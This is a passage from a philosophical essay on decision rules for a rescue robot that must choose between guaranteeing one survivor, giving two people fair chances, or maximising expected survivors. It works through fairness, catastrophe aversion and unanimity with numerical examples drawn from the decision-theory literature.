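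The same thing can happen with the two air lines. Suppose they come from one batch, and the robot thinks it equally likely that every line in the batch works 90 per cent of the time or 10 per cent of the time. Ann and Ben each have a 0.5 chance of surviving, but the probability that nobody survives is the average of 0.01 and 0.81, which is 0.41, compared with 0.25 for independent lines. Anyone who puts extra value on at least one person surviving therefore has a good reason to check how estimates may fail together, but this doesn't justify the extra value.

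### Whether these are reasons of fairness

None of these reasons concerns fairness between Ann and Ben. The language, the gas valve and the unreliable estimate would matter just as much if we swapped their names. A child at home may well have a claim of its own, but that claim should be counted alongside Ann's and Ben's, and it doesn't settle how to treat the two of them.

Any rule that looks only at the number of survivors ranks Named and Coin equally, since exactly one person lives under each, so it gives no reason to toss the coin. Adler and colleagues use a similar example to show that these rules do not rank equal risks above unequal ones. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that only Ann survives, a 50 per cent chance that only Ben does and a 40 per cent chance that nobody does. Changing the first two figures to 30 per cent each makes Ann's and Ben's chances equal, but the score stays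 the same whatever the transform, because the probability of one survivor is still 60 per cent.

Valuing the first survivor more highly also faces an objection. Linnerooth-Buyer reports that many people find aversion to large numbers of deaths morally repugnant, because it implies that the value of a life depends on whether people die together. With a bonus of 8, rescuing Ann is worth nine units if Ben has died and one unit if he is safe. A defender can reply that the extra eight units measure the value of having somebody left, and that Ann's own life is worth one unit either way. This seems a fair reply if a survivor is needed to preserve a language or close a valve, but otherwise it is hard to say what the extra units are for.

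Linnerooth-Buyer separates this attitude from an aversion to *collective* risks, in which one event decides everyone's fate and individuals have little control over it. She thinks this aversion may be easier to defend ethically, although people often call it irrational. But it doesn't support the guarantee intuition, because a single coin toss decides both people's fates under Coin, just as a single jack does under Together. Someone who dislikes collective risks should therefore prefer Separate to either.

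### Keeney's conflict

Fairness and the wish for a survivor come into direct conflict when people's risks are independent. Let Ann's survival chance be *p*₁ and Ben's *p*₂, and give a score of 0 to no survivors, *b* to one and 1 to two. Both live with probability *p*₁*p*₂, and exactly one lives with probability *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 2*p*₁*p*₂. The expected score is therefore

*b*(*p*₁ + *p*₂) + (1 − 2*b*)*p*₁*p*₂

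The first term depends only on the expected number of survivors. If we hold that number fixed, the ranking depends only on the product *p*₁*p*₂, which is largest when the two chances are equal. A rule that values one survivor more than half as much as two has *b* above 0.5, so 1 − 2*b* is negative and a smaller product gives a higher value. The rule therefore ranks unequal chances above equal ones.

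| Chances | Expected survivors | Nobody survives | Exactly one survives | Both survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 1 | 9% | 82% | 9% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Equalising the chances moves 32 percentage points of probability from the middle outcome to the two extremes, split evenly. A rule that depends only on the number of deaths can favour this change only if it ranks the wider spread higher, which means being *risk-prone* about deaths. Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* that any such rule that favours equal risks must be risk-prone, so it can't also avoid catastrophes.

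Bernard and colleagues extend the conflict to any number of people with independent risks and to their broader definition of a catastrophe. Moving an amount δ of survival chance from the safer of two people to the other, without reversing their order, raises the probability that both die by δ × (gap − δ), where the gap is the initial difference between their survival chances. In the table, δ is 0.4 and the gap is 0.8, so the increase is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Including other people doesn't remove the conflict, because adding their independent risks to the total never turns an aversion to spread into a liking for it.

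However, the conflict depends on the risks staying independent. Bernard and colleagues start with two people who have a 50 per cent and a 25 per cent risk of death, and a 12.5 per cent chance that both die. A policy equalises their risks at 37.5 per cent each. Depending on how the policy correlates their deaths, the chance that both die can fall to zero, stay at 12.5 per cent or rise to 37.5 per cent. They show that equalising the risks is certain to be more catastrophic if it also makes them more correlated.

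Suppose the robot has two air lines for Ann and Ben, one that works 90 per cent of the time and another that works 10 per cent of the time. Replacing them with two lines that each work half the time would be fairer to whoever was going to get the bad one, but would make it more likely that both people die. If the robot instead tosses a coin to decide who gets the good line, Ann and Ben each have a 50 per cent chance of surviving, and the probability that nobody survives stays at 9 per cent. The coin toss makes their fates negatively correlated, because only one of them can get the good line. A designer who can randomise who gets the better protection can therefore equalise their chances without making it more likely that both die. If randomising is impossible, for instance because the good line reaches only Ann, the designer has to choose between equal chances and a lower risk that both die.

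The formula also shows how counting survivors relates to the chance-based rules, a question that *Evaluating life or death prospects*, by Luc Bovens and Marc Fleurbaey, examines for independent risks. If *b* is 1, all that matters is whether anybody survives. The rule then maximises 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂), which means minimising the product of the two chances of death. Minimising a product is the same as minimising the sum of the logarithms, so the rule ranks options by the sum of −ln(1 − *p*) for each person, which is a convex transform of survival chances. Raising somebody's chance from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.69 to this sum, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.12. The rule therefore favours helping people who are already likely to live, because they offer the best prospect of a survivor.

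If *b* is 0, the rule gives value only to outcomes in which both people survive. For independent risks, it maximises *p*₁*p*₂, as the logarithmic version of ex ante prioritarianism does. The logarithmic version therefore ranks these risks exactly as someone who treats one death as no better than two would, even though it seems to express concern for the person with the lowest chance.

Both matches hold for any number of people. Suppose Ann has a 0.8 chance of surviving and Ben has a 0.2 chance, and the robot can add ten percentage points to one of them. Helping Ann is better for someone who wants at least one survivor, because it leaves an 8 per cent chance that nobody survives, compared with 14 per cent if the robot helps Ben. Helping Ben is better for someone who wants no deaths, because it gives a 24 per cent chance that both survive, compared with 18 per cent if the robot helps Ann. The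 matches do not hold when the risks are linked. For example, when *q* is 0.5, the logarithmic rule ranks Coin equal to Together, even though both people can survive only under Together.

A decision rule can still include both concerns as separate terms. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985) combines the number of deaths, the fairness of the process and the fairness of the result in a single model. A simple version for Ann and Ben could score two survivors at 1 and one survivor at 0.95, then subtract 0.1 if the robot denies either person any chance of survival. At *q* = 0.9, Coin scores 0.95, Together 0.9 and Named 0.85. The robot would secure a survivor if it could toss a coin, but would use the jack if the only alternative was to pick Ann outright.

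### How strong the preference has to be

The weak form of the guarantee intuition needs only a slight preference for the first survivor, while the strong form at *q* = 0.9 needs a much stronger one. There are four common ways to build such a preference into a rule, each with a number that sets its strength.

A *power rule* raises the number of survivors to the power *a*, where *a* is between 0 and 1 (*a* = 0.5 gives the square root). One certain survivor scores 1 and Together scores 0.9 × 2ᵃ, so the certain survivor scores higher only if *a* is below about 0.152. At *a* = 0.15, a second survivor adds 0.11 to the first survivor's score of 1. The bonus rule gives the certain survivor 1 + *B* and Together 0.9 × (2 + *B*), so the certain survivor scores higher only if *B* is more than 8 lives.

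Another approach values every life equally but changes how the rule treats probabilities. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that it can be rational to care about how a gamble's results are spread as well as about their average. On her view, we value a gamble by starting with its worst result and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. If the weight is the probability raised to a power *k*, Together scores 2 × 0.9ᵏ, which is less than 1 only when *k* is above about 6.6. Psychologists also use probability weights to describe how people distort probabilities, but Buchak's weights are meant to express a reasonable attitude to risk.

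When *k* is a whole number, the score is the expected worst result from *k* independent runs of the gamble. At *k* = 7, the jack would have to hold seven times in a row to save anyone, which happens 48 per cent of the time. Together therefore scores 0.96, slightly less than the certain survivor.

Finally, a *worst-case average* is the average number of survivors in the worst share *s* of cases. Banks use the same idea, called expected shortfall, to measure how much they could lose. When *q* is 0.9, nobody survives in the worst 10 per cent of cases. If *s* is 20 per cent, half of the cases counted have no survivors and half have two, so Together averages 1 and ties with the certain survivor. Any smaller share favours the certain survivor.

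| Rule | Score for one certain survivor | Score for Together at *q* = 0.9 | The certain survivor wins if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of the number saved | 1 | 0.9 × 2ᵃ | *a* is below about 0.152 |
| Bonus for any survivor | 1 + *B* | 0.9 × (2 + *B*) | *B* is above 8 |
| Weighted probabilities | 1 | 2 × 0.9ᵏ | *k* is above about 6.6 |
| Average of the worst cases | 1 | 2(*s* − 0.1)/*s*, or 0 if *s* is below 0.1 | *s* is below 20% |

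All four settings reject an option that gives both Ann and Ben a much better chance of survival than a coin toss would. The last two rules at least avoid the charge of valuing lives unequally, since each survivor counts as one. That is an advantage for anyone who thinks the robot should not treat Ann's life as worth more when Ben is dead.

The rules also differ on Separate. If each air line works 90 per cent of the time, there are 1.8 expected survivors, as with the jack, but only a 1 per cent chance that nobody survives. With *a* = 0.15, *B* = 9 or *k* = 7, the first three rules rank this above one certain survivor, but the worst-case average ranks it below. If *s* is 15 per cent, that average covers the 1 per cent of cases with no survivors and another 14 per cent with one survivor, which gives 0.93. It stays below 1 for every share below 20 per cent. The rule gives up 0.8 expected survivors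 to remove a 1 per cent risk because it leaves out the 81 per cent of cases in which both people live.

### Larger emergencies and extra bystanders

A setting chosen for two people may give very different results when thousands are in danger. Suppose a flood-control system can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a 50% chance of saving 100,000 and otherwise save nobody. The gamble has 50,000 expected survivors, but the power rule with *a* = 0.15 still favors saving the 1,000, with scores of 2.818 for the certain option and 2.812 for the gamble.

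Under a power rule, only the ratio between the numbers of people saved matters, not their absolute size. At *a* = 0.15, saving any number of people for certain beats an even chance of saving up to about 101 times as many. A person who adopted this exponent to protect Ann or Ben would therefore let an expected 49,000 more people die in the flood.

The bonus rule with *B* = 9 leads to almost the opposite choice. The certain option scores 1,009 and the gamble scores about 50,005, so the system gambles. It would still choose to save 1,000 people for certain over an even chance of saving 2,000, but not over an even chance of saving 2,010. A bonus worth nine lives can decide a case involving two people but hardly matters in one involving thousands. Whether this is a fault depends on what the bonus represents. If it represents the nine neighbours who needed somebody to close a valve, it should stay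 at nine, but if it represents the survival of a whole community, it should be much larger when the whole community is at risk.

| Rule and setting | Switching point for Ann and Ben | Switching point if a safe bystander also counts | Number an even chance must save to match 1,000 for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected survivors | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2,000 |
| Power, *a* = 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.61 | about 101,600 |
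| Bonus, *B* = 9 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 2,009 |
| Weighted probabilities, *k* = 7 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 128,000 |
| Worst 15 per cent of cases | 0.93 | 0.93 | no number is enough |

The worst-case average is the most extreme of the four. With *s* at 15 per cent, any gamble with a 15 per cent chance of saving nobody scores zero. It therefore ranks saving one person for certain above an 85 per cent chance of saving a million, whereas the other three rules rank the gamble higher.

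Bystanders are a problem for the power and bonus rules, as they were for Fleurbaey's criterion. If the firefighter standing safely outside counts as a survivor, somebody is certain to survive whatever the robot does. The bonus then no longer affects the choice, and the power rule's switching point falls from 0.90 to 0.61. As a result, at *q* = 0.9 the robot uses the jack under both rules. Choices under the other two rules don't change, because one extra safe person adds exactly one to every score.

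A bonus for any survivor treats Sunstein's three problems alike, because if the United States has 300 million people, a 200-million-death catastrophe still leaves 100 million alive. Even the power rule with *a* = 0.15, which accepted such a large loss in the flood, makes the possible catastrophe only about 1.5 times as important as 200 certain deaths. Under this rule, most of the value comes from the first few survivors, whom the catastrophe doesn't threaten. Anyone who shares Sunstein's concern needs a rule in which value drops steeply at the point where a society can no longer function, which probably comes long before the last person dies.

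Designers could count only the people inside the building, but then they have to define where one incident ends and another begins. Suppose a second collapsed building stands next door, with two more people and its own independent jack. If the robot considers each building separately, it saves one person for certain in each under all four rules, for a total of two. If it considers both buildings together, using both jacks gives 3.6 expected survivors and a 1 per cent chance that nobody survives. It then uses the jacks under every rule except the worst-case average.

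With 1,000 such buildings, it no longer refuses. Using every jack would save about 1,800 people, with a standard deviation of 19, whereas securing one survivor in each building would save exactly 1,000. All four rules favor the jacks when applied to the total but reject them when applied to each building separately. If a manufacturer installed any of these rules in 1,000 robots, and each robot applied it only to its own building, the robots would save about 800 fewer people in order to avoid a danger that almost disappears across the whole fleet. Someone who cares about each pair as a pair, perhaps because each is the last of a family, could accept that loss, but it is much harder to accept for someone who only wanted to be cautious.

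## Whether a guaranteed survivor may cost everyone some chance of survival

If the robot tosses a coin to decide whom to save, Ann and Ben each have a 50 per cent chance of living. If it uses a jack that holds with probability 0.51, each has a 51 per cent chance. The jack is the better choice whether we count expected survivors, give priority to the badly off or apply leximin. Under a rule that requires a guaranteed survivor, the robot must toss the coin, even though both people would choose the jack if they thought only of their own survival.

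How much they lose depends on *q*. If *q* is 0.51, each gives up one percentage point of survival chance to remove a 49 per cent risk that both die. If *q* is 0.9, each gives up 40 points to remove a 10 per cent risk. Someone could reasonably accept the first trade and refuse the second.

Choosing Named over Together is different, because Ann is better off under Named. Her survival is guaranteed, and only Ben is worse off, since his chance drops from *q* to zero. He can complain that this is unfair, but the unanimity condition doesn't support his complaint, because he and Ann prefer different options.

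### The case for letting unanimity bind

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, reject the unanimity condition but state the case for it well. A rescuer who follows it can tell each person that she weighed their possible gains and losses as their own guardian would have with the same information. If the jack slips, the robot's operators could say this to both families. If the robot tosses a coin instead and Ben loses, they would have to tell his family that it gave him a lower chance of survival to guarantee that somebody would live, although that guarantee did nothing for him.

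When the only outcomes are life and death, overriding unanimity also always lowers the expected number of survivors. If everyone has a better chance under one option, their chances add up to more expected survivors. At *q* = 0.51 the difference is only 0.02, but it can't be zero.

The condition concerns only what is good for each person. Suppose Ann and Ben are siblings who both want their parents to keep at least one child. They might then agree on the coin at *q* = 0.51, and the robot would be doing what they want. If nine neighbours need Ann or Ben to close a gas valve, the coin is better for the neighbours, so the people affected no longer all favour the jack. The guarantee overrides everyone only when nobody has a stake in there being a survivor, and it is then hard to say for whose sake the robot secures one.

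Exactly one life depends on the choice, whether or not the jack would hold. If it would hold, using it saves the person who would have lost the toss, and if it would slip, tossing the coin saves the person who would have won. The jack is slightly more likely than the coin to be the choice that saves that person. Someone who still prefers the coin must think saving a person matters more when no one would otherwise survive.

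Another argument for unanimity, suggested by Peter Hammond and Serge-Christophe Kolm and discussed by Fleurbaey, is that people have a right to take risks and should bear the results. Fleurbaey replies that holding people responsible for their choices normally means leaving those choices out of the evaluation. The evaluation would then disregard people's expected well-being, which their choices affect, and consider their luck. To support unanimity, it would have to do the opposite. The argument also doesn't apply here, because the robot takes the risk and Ann and Ben have chosen nothing.

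### Deciding as if with full information

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve begin their argument against unanimity with a 2009 decision by the US Preventive Services Task Force on routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49. The task force judged that the expected harms slightly outweighed the expected benefits for each woman, and recommended against routine screening. But without it, more women die early from cancers that doctors could have found in time.

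To isolate the issue, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve imagine two children, Adam and Bill, who are going blind. A stranger, Teresa, can make only one of two medicines, and will give it to both children. The first leaves both with a considerable impairment (a utility of 0.8). The second leaves one with perfect sight (1) and the other with a severe impairment (0.65), and each child has an equal chance of either outcome. Each child's expected utility is 0.825 with the second medicine, so unanimity favours it. But Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that if Teresa knew which child would do badly, she would rightly choose the first medicine to help that child.

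Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve then consider cases in which Teresa knows progressively less. If she knows that Bill would do badly but his guardian doesn't, she can't justify the second medicine by pointing to the guardian's consent. If nobody knows this, but Teresa could easily find out, she should. In the original case she can't find out, but she knows that she would choose the first medicine whatever she learned. They conclude that she should choose it now, because a person who would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible state should already rank them that way.

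This is a strong argument against unanimity for Adam and Bill, but it doesn't support the guarantee. With full information, a rescuer would use the jack if it was going to hold and toss the coin if it was going to slip, so no single choice is right in every state. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say that their argument has no force when everyone's results are perfectly correlated.

The argument can never override unanimity when the only outcomes are life and death and more survivors are always better. If a fully informed rescuer would choose an option in every state, that option must save at least as many people as any other in every state, so it has at least as many expected survivors. No other option can then give everyone a better chance of survival, because it would have more expected survivors.

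Fleurbaey's own criterion does override Ann and Ben, but in the opposite direction. With square roots, it uses the jack at *q* = 0.3 because a coin, though it would give each of them a 50 per cent chance, is sure to leave one alive and one dead. Under his rules with fixed weights on the worse-off and better-off positions, one survivor is worth the weight on the better-off position, so a switching point of 0.9 requires that weight to be nine times the weight on the worse-off position. Such a rule would still respect unanimity whenever people keep the same relative positions in every state, but it would not be egalitarian.

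Fleurbaey traces catastrophe avoidance to worry about later generations, but his framework already includes future people in the population, so it counts their loss without a special aversion to catastrophe. This answers someone whose reason is later generations, but not someone who simply thinks that losing both Ann and Ben is more than twice as bad as losing one of them.

### Two ways to resist unanimity

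Bovens (2014), in *Evaluating risky prospects*, is more sympathetic to that person. He imagines a policy analyst comparing two contaminated foods. With either food, each of three people has a two in three chance of staying healthy. The first food kills all three in one of three equally likely states, and the second kills exactly one person in every state. The analyst might think the first is worse because everyone could die, or that the second is worse because it is sure to leave people unequal. Bovens suggests that avoiding catastrophe may matter more when the worst outcome is death, and that avoiding inequality may matter more when the worst outcome is a ruinous medical bill.

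He measures the concern about catastrophe by taking the average well-being in each state, averaging the square roots of those figures across states and squaring the result. The second food scores 0.67 and the first 0.44. The first would score higher only if it gave each person more than about an 82 per cent chance of staying healthy. An analyst who used this measure would therefore give three people a 67 per cent chance each even if the first food offered each of them 80 per cent. The formula makes the concern precise, but it doesn't show why the concern should override what all three people want.

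Another objection is that the unanimity condition isn't well defined. Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, argues that a person's prospects can depend on how we refer to that person. If we use their names, Ann and Ben both do better with a 51 per cent jack. But we could also refer to them as the person who would win the toss and the person who would lose it. The winner's chance is 100 per cent with the coin and only 51 per cent with the jack, so the jack is no longer better for both.

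*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* examines two ways to complete the definition. The "subvaluationist" reading requires that everyone do better under at least one acceptable way of referring to them, while the "supervaluationist" reading requires that they do better under all of them. The paper argues that the subvaluationist reading amounts to a version of utilitarianism. For example, if the rescuer calls Ann and Ben the person on the left and the person on the right, without knowing which is Ann, each has a 50 per cent chance under Named. Unanimity would then favour any jack that gives each of them a better than 50 per cent chance over Named as well as over Coin.

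The paper favors the supervaluationist reading. This reading would help the guarantee if "the winner of the toss" were an acceptable description, because the condition would then not rank Coin and Together. But accepting descriptions of that kind would also stop the condition from recommending a vaccine that lowers everyone's risk of death, since "the person who will have a fatal reaction" does worse with the vaccine. That seems too serious a drawback, so defenders of the guarantee probably do better to admit that they are overriding unanimity.

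### When risks are independent

In *Evaluating life or death prospects*, Bovens and Fleurbaey find that the conflict doesn't arise while all risks are independent. To see why, let one survivor be worth *b* and two be worth 1. Raising Ann's chance by one percentage point adds *b* per unit of probability if Ben dies and 1 − *b* if he lives. If Ben's chance is *p*₂, the score therefore rises by

0.01 × [*b*(1 − *p*₂) + (1 − *b*)*p*₂]

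which is positive for every *b* between 0 and 1. An option that gives both people a better chance always scores higher, however strongly the rule favours the first survivor. The same holds in larger groups, provided each extra survivor adds some value.

A robot that only chooses between pairs of independent air lines can therefore use a rule that favours the first survivor without overriding both Ann and Ben. The conflict returns when an option links their fates, either in the same direction, as the jack does, or in opposite directions, as the coin does. Keeney's conflict, by contrast, is between avoiding catastrophe and giving people equal chances, and it arises even when risks are independent.

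### Adding the concerns together

A designer who values both fair chances and a guaranteed survivor might score each and add the scores. Economists have proposed several rules that add scores in this way, but some combine two forms of equality and leave out the guarantee.

Ben Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler's *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty* (1997) discusses averaging two applications of the Gini index, a standard measure of income inequality. The first applies the index to people's expected incomes, and the second applies it to each final distribution and averages the results. For two people, the corresponding measure of welfare weights the lower number by 3/4 and the higher by 1/4. Named then scores 0.25 on both applications. Coin scores 0.5 for its equal chances and 0.25 for its unequal results, or 0.375 on average. Together scores *q* on both. At *q* = 0.5 the average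 ranks Together first, Coin second and Named last, so it rewards equal chances and equal results but not the guarantee of a survivor.

Fleurbaey objects that sums like this combine the drawbacks of both parts, and the rescue case supports him. At *q* = 0.4 the sum ranks the jack above a coin toss, although the coin toss would give each person a better chance of survival, so it violates unanimity. It also ranks Coin above Named, which conflicts with state dominance.

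Gajdos and Maurin use a weaker condition that combines the two: an option is at least as good overall if it is at least as good for each person considered alone and in each state considered alone. With a few further assumptions, this leads to the intermediate rules they defend. One is that multiplying every income by the same number never changes the ranking, which has no obvious meaning for life and death. *An inequality measure for stochastic allocations* (Chew and Sagi, 2012) adds a term for the correlation between people's results. Its measure can favour both a shared destiny and lotteries over unfair allocations, so it too can put Together first and Named last.

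Keeney and Winkler's *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* is more useful because it also includes the number of deaths, so it can represent a preference for the first survivor. But its term for fairness in the final result can cancel that preference. If the simple version values one survivor at 0.95 and subtracts 0.1 for denying anyone a chance, subtracting a further 0.3 when one person lives and the other dies gives Coin 0.65 and Named 0.55. The jack then beats both at *q* = 0.7. A designer who chose each number separately could build in a strong preference for a survivor and then accidentally remove most of it. *Equity Considerations in Public Risks Evaluation* instead compares whole distributions of deaths and works out which axioms are compatible, which could reveal such conflicts before anyone chooses the numbers.

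Bovens offers a method with four settings, for individual risk, unequal chances, unequal results and catastrophe. Each setting is an Atkinson parameter γ, and the method weights the chance-based and outcome-based parts in proportion to their settings. In his example, γ is 1.5 for catastrophe and 0.5 for the other three. Named and Coin then both score 0.25, because the dislike of individual risk cancels the dislike of unequal chances. Together scores *q*²/3, since at γ = 1.5 any chance that nobody survives reduces the outcome-based part to zero.

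The switching point is about 0.87, so this rule still chooses the jack at *q* = 0.9. The rule puts extreme weight on avoiding the loss of everyone, but it also penalises the option with a guaranteed survivor for leaving somebody dead. If the analyst removes the penalty for unequal results and changes nothing else, the switching point rises to 1. A small adjustment to a setting that seems to be about equality can therefore determine whether the robot ever gambles.

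### Strict priority for a survivor

Designers can rank the concerns instead of assigning them weights. The robot first minimises the probability that nobody survives, and considers fair chances only to break ties. Stefánsson's principle for Ahmed and Bogart permits this ranking.

If the tie-breaker were based only on equality, the robot would toss a coin between Ann and Ben even if it could save Ann for certain and give Ben a 90 per cent chance. Using the sum of the square roots of their survival chances avoids this. The resulting rule ranks Coin above Named, and ranks both above Together whenever *q* is below 1. Many people with the guarantee intuition seem to want this ranking.

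The problem arises when the robot also has two independent air lines that each work 90 per cent of the time. The table compares this version of Separate with the other options and also lists the scores from two of the sums. The second sum is Keeney and Winkler's model without the penalty for unequal results.

| Option | Ann's and Ben's chances | Expected survivors | Nobody survives | Gini sum | Survivor and fairness sum |
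|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0% | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Coin | 0.5 each | 1 | 0% | 0.375 | 0.95 |
| Separate, *r* = 0.9 | 0.9 each | 1.8 | 1% | 0.878 | 0.981 |
| Together, *q* = 0.9 | 0.9 each | 1.8 | 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Strict priority ranks Coin first. Compared with the air lines, Coin lowers Ann's and Ben's chances of survival by 40 percentage points each to remove a 1 per cent risk that nobody survives. It also guarantees that one of them dies, whereas the air lines give an 81 per cent chance that both survive. Both sums rank the air lines above Coin, though the Gini sum ranks the jack highest.

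Strict priority is also very sensitive to small errors. Suppose digging somebody out works 99.9 per cent of the time instead of always, leaving a 0.1 per cent risk of losing both people. With air lines that work 96.9 per cent of the time, that risk is 0.096 per cent, so the robot uses the lines. If the estimate for the lines falls to 96.8 per cent, the risk rises to 0.102 per cent and the robot tosses the coin. This 0.1-point drop cuts each person's chance of survival from about 97 per cent to about 50.

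The ranking also depends on the order of priorities. In one of Bovens's examples, the analyst first reduces individual risk and uses catastrophe avoidance only to break ties. For Ann and Ben at *q* = 0.5, this puts Named first, Coin second and Together last. It guarantees a survivor, but only by letting the robot pick Ann outright. Bovens thinks concentrating risk on one person in this way may strike us as inhumane in food safety.

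### A minimum probability of a survivor

A floor is a less demanding version of the same idea. The robot sets aside any option with less than, say, a 95 per cent probability of at least one survivor, then picks the remaining option with the highest square-root score. Separate at *r* = 0.9 passes, with a 99 per cent probability of a survivor, and the robot uses the air lines because Separate scores 1.90 and Coin scores 1.41. Together at *q* = 0.9 doesn't pass, so if the jack and the coin are the only options, the robot tosses the coin.

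The floor is the switching point, so it is easy to explain to a city council. It also lets people ask for a very high probability of a survivor without treating the last one per cent as more important than everything else. But it still overrides unanimity when risks are linked. At *q* = 0.94 the robot tosses the coin, and each person gives up 44 percentage points of survival chance to remove a 6 per cent risk that no one survives. A floor of 80 per cent would limit the sacrifice in such a choice to less than 30 points each.

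Designers also need a second rule for emergencies in which no option meets the floor. Suppose the robot can use only a jack with *q* = 0.9 or two independent air lines with *r* = 0.7. The lines have a 91 per cent probability of leaving a survivor, so both options miss the floor. If the robot picks the option most likely to leave a survivor, it uses the lines. Compared with the jack, this lowers each person's chance of survival by 20 percentage points and the risk of losing both people by one point. It would be better to fall back on the square-root score, which selects the jack.

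Whether the air lines pass depends on how their failures are linked. If each works 90 per cent of the time, the risk that both fail can be anywhere from 0 to 10 per cent. It stays within the 5 per cent allowance only if the correlation between the two failures is below about 0.44. A cautious designer can avoid estimating the correlation, because the probability that somebody survives is never lower than the highest individual survival chance. Any option that gives one person at least a 95 per cent chance therefore passes, however the risks are linked. But relying on this bound alone would exclude the two air lines and favour concentrating protection on one person.

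### The rules side by side

Unanimity requires a switching point of 0.5 against Coin, and state dominance requires a tie between Named and Coin unless unfairness counts as part of the outcome. A rule that protects a guaranteed survivor against Together and also prefers a fair coin to picking Ann therefore always violates unanimity, and it violates state dominance unless it counts unfairness as part of the outcome. The entries below cover only life-and-death choices. When well-being comes in degrees, a rule that applies a concave transform to each person's outcome also violates unanimity.

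| Rule | Switching point against Named | Switching point against Coin | Named or Coin? | Respects unanimity? | Respects state dominance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected survivors | 0.5 | 0.5 | equal | yes | yes |
| Concave transform of each person's outcome | 0.5 | 0.5 | equal | yes | yes |
| Expected equally distributed equivalent, square root | 0.25 | 0.25 | equal | no | yes |
| Average of squared survival chances | 0.71 | 0.5 | Named | yes | no |
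| Square roots of survival chances | 0.25 | 0.5 | Coin | yes | no |
| Logarithms of survival chances | 0 | 0.5 | Coin | yes | no |
| Leximin on survival chances | 0 | 0.5 | Coin | yes | no |
| Lowest and average chance, equal weights | 0.25 | 0.5 | Coin | yes | no |
| Expected survivors minus 0.5 for denying a chance | 0.25 | 0.5 | Coin | yes | if unfairness is part of the outcome |
| Square root of the number saved | 0.71 | 0.71 | equal | no | yes |
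| Number saved to the power 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.90 | equal | no | yes |
| Bonus of nine lives for any survivor | 0.91 | 0.91 | equal | no | yes |
| Weighted probabilities, *k* = 7 | 0.91 | 0.91 | equal | no | yes |
| Average of the worst 15 per cent of cases | 0.93 | 0.93 | equal | no | yes |
| Half-and-half Gini sum | 0.25 | 0.375 | Coin | no | no |
| Four settings, γ = 1.5 for catastrophe and 0.5 for the rest | 0.87 | 0.87 | equal | no | yes |
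| One survivor worth 0.95, minus 0.1 for denying a chance | 0.85 | 0.95 | Coin | no | if unfairness is part of the outcome |
| Strict priority for a survivor, then square roots of chances | 1 | 1 | Coin | no | no |
| Floor of 95 per cent, then square roots of chances | 0.95 | 0.95 | Coin | no | no |

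## Decisions made in several steps or with changing information

The square-root rule ranks tossing a coin (a score of 1.414) above choosing Ann outright (a score of 1). Suppose the robot tosses the coin and Ann wins, but the robot hasn't started digging. If it now digs her out, the survival chances are 1 and 0, and the score is 1. If it tosses again, they are 0.5 each, and the score is 1.414. So under the rule the robot should toss again, and the same calculation applies after every toss.

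The loop can continue even if delay makes rescue less likely. If each toss cuts the remaining chance of a successful rescue by a tenth, one more toss still multiplies the current score by 1.34. The robot therefore keeps tossing, and after 20 tosses it has about a 12 per cent chance of saving anyone. It stops only if the next toss would more than halve the remaining chance.

The mistake is to score another toss as if the robot will act on the result. A robot that correctly predicts its own later choices avoids this mistake but behaves strangely. If there is time for exactly six tosses, it uses all six, which leaves each person with a 27 per cent chance. If there is time for seven, it predicts that it would use them all, judges the loss in survival chances too great, and picks Ann without tossing. If there is time for eight, it tosses once and digs out the winner.

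Leximin has the same problem, as does any other rule that ranks Coin above Named and depends only on the remaining chances. Rules that rank Named and Coin equally give no reason to toss the coin even once.

### What the robot has to remember

One remedy is for the robot to commit to a plan before the toss. It scores the whole plan of tossing once and digging out the winner, then follows that plan without recalculating. It has to store the plan and the result of the toss. If it loses these records in a restart, or a second robot takes over without them, the tossing begins again.

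The other remedy is to count chances that people have already had. In an example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one treat and two children, and would rather toss a coin than give the treat outright to either child. After the toss, the loser points out that she still prefers tossing and asks for another toss. She can answer that he has had his chance. On this view, which Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal also take, a risk that someone has run still matters after it is over.

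Suppose the robot tosses a second time only if Ann wins the first toss. Measured from before the first toss, Ann's chance is then 0.25 and Ben's is 0.75, for a score of 1.366. If the robot instead digs Ann out when she wins the first toss, both chances stay at 0.5 and the score stays at 1.414, so the robot should dig.

But Stefánsson notices that this answer doesn't always rule out a second toss. If the robot would have tossed again whoever won the first, both chances stay at 0.5, so counting past chances gives no reason against tossing again. He thinks a second toss would still clearly be wrong. In a rescue, the delay would usually be enough reason not to toss again, but otherwise the robot needs a separate reason to treat the first result as final.

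This remedy also requires the robot to keep more information than an ordinary activity log contains, because such a log records only what happened. The robot also needs the probability of each result in earlier draws and what it would have done after the results that didn't occur.

### When a draw is final

Stefánsson's own answer is that a lottery settles competing claims to a scarce good. Once the hospital has drawn lots for the kidney, the loser's prospects are worse, but his claim is no stronger. Ittay Nissan-Rozen explains the same judgement by saying that the winner now owns the kidney, so a second lottery would be unfair to her. Stefánsson thinks the two explanations can both be right.

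Past chances don't always count, though. Suppose miners draw lots to decide who goes underground, and the mine then collapses on the one who went. All the miners had the same chance of being trapped, but Stefánsson thinks the trapped miner has as much priority as if there had been no lottery, because the collapse changed the strength of the miners' claims. So the robot has to distinguish a draw that settled who would be rescued from one that only decided who would be in danger, and it can't do that from a list of past probabilities alone.

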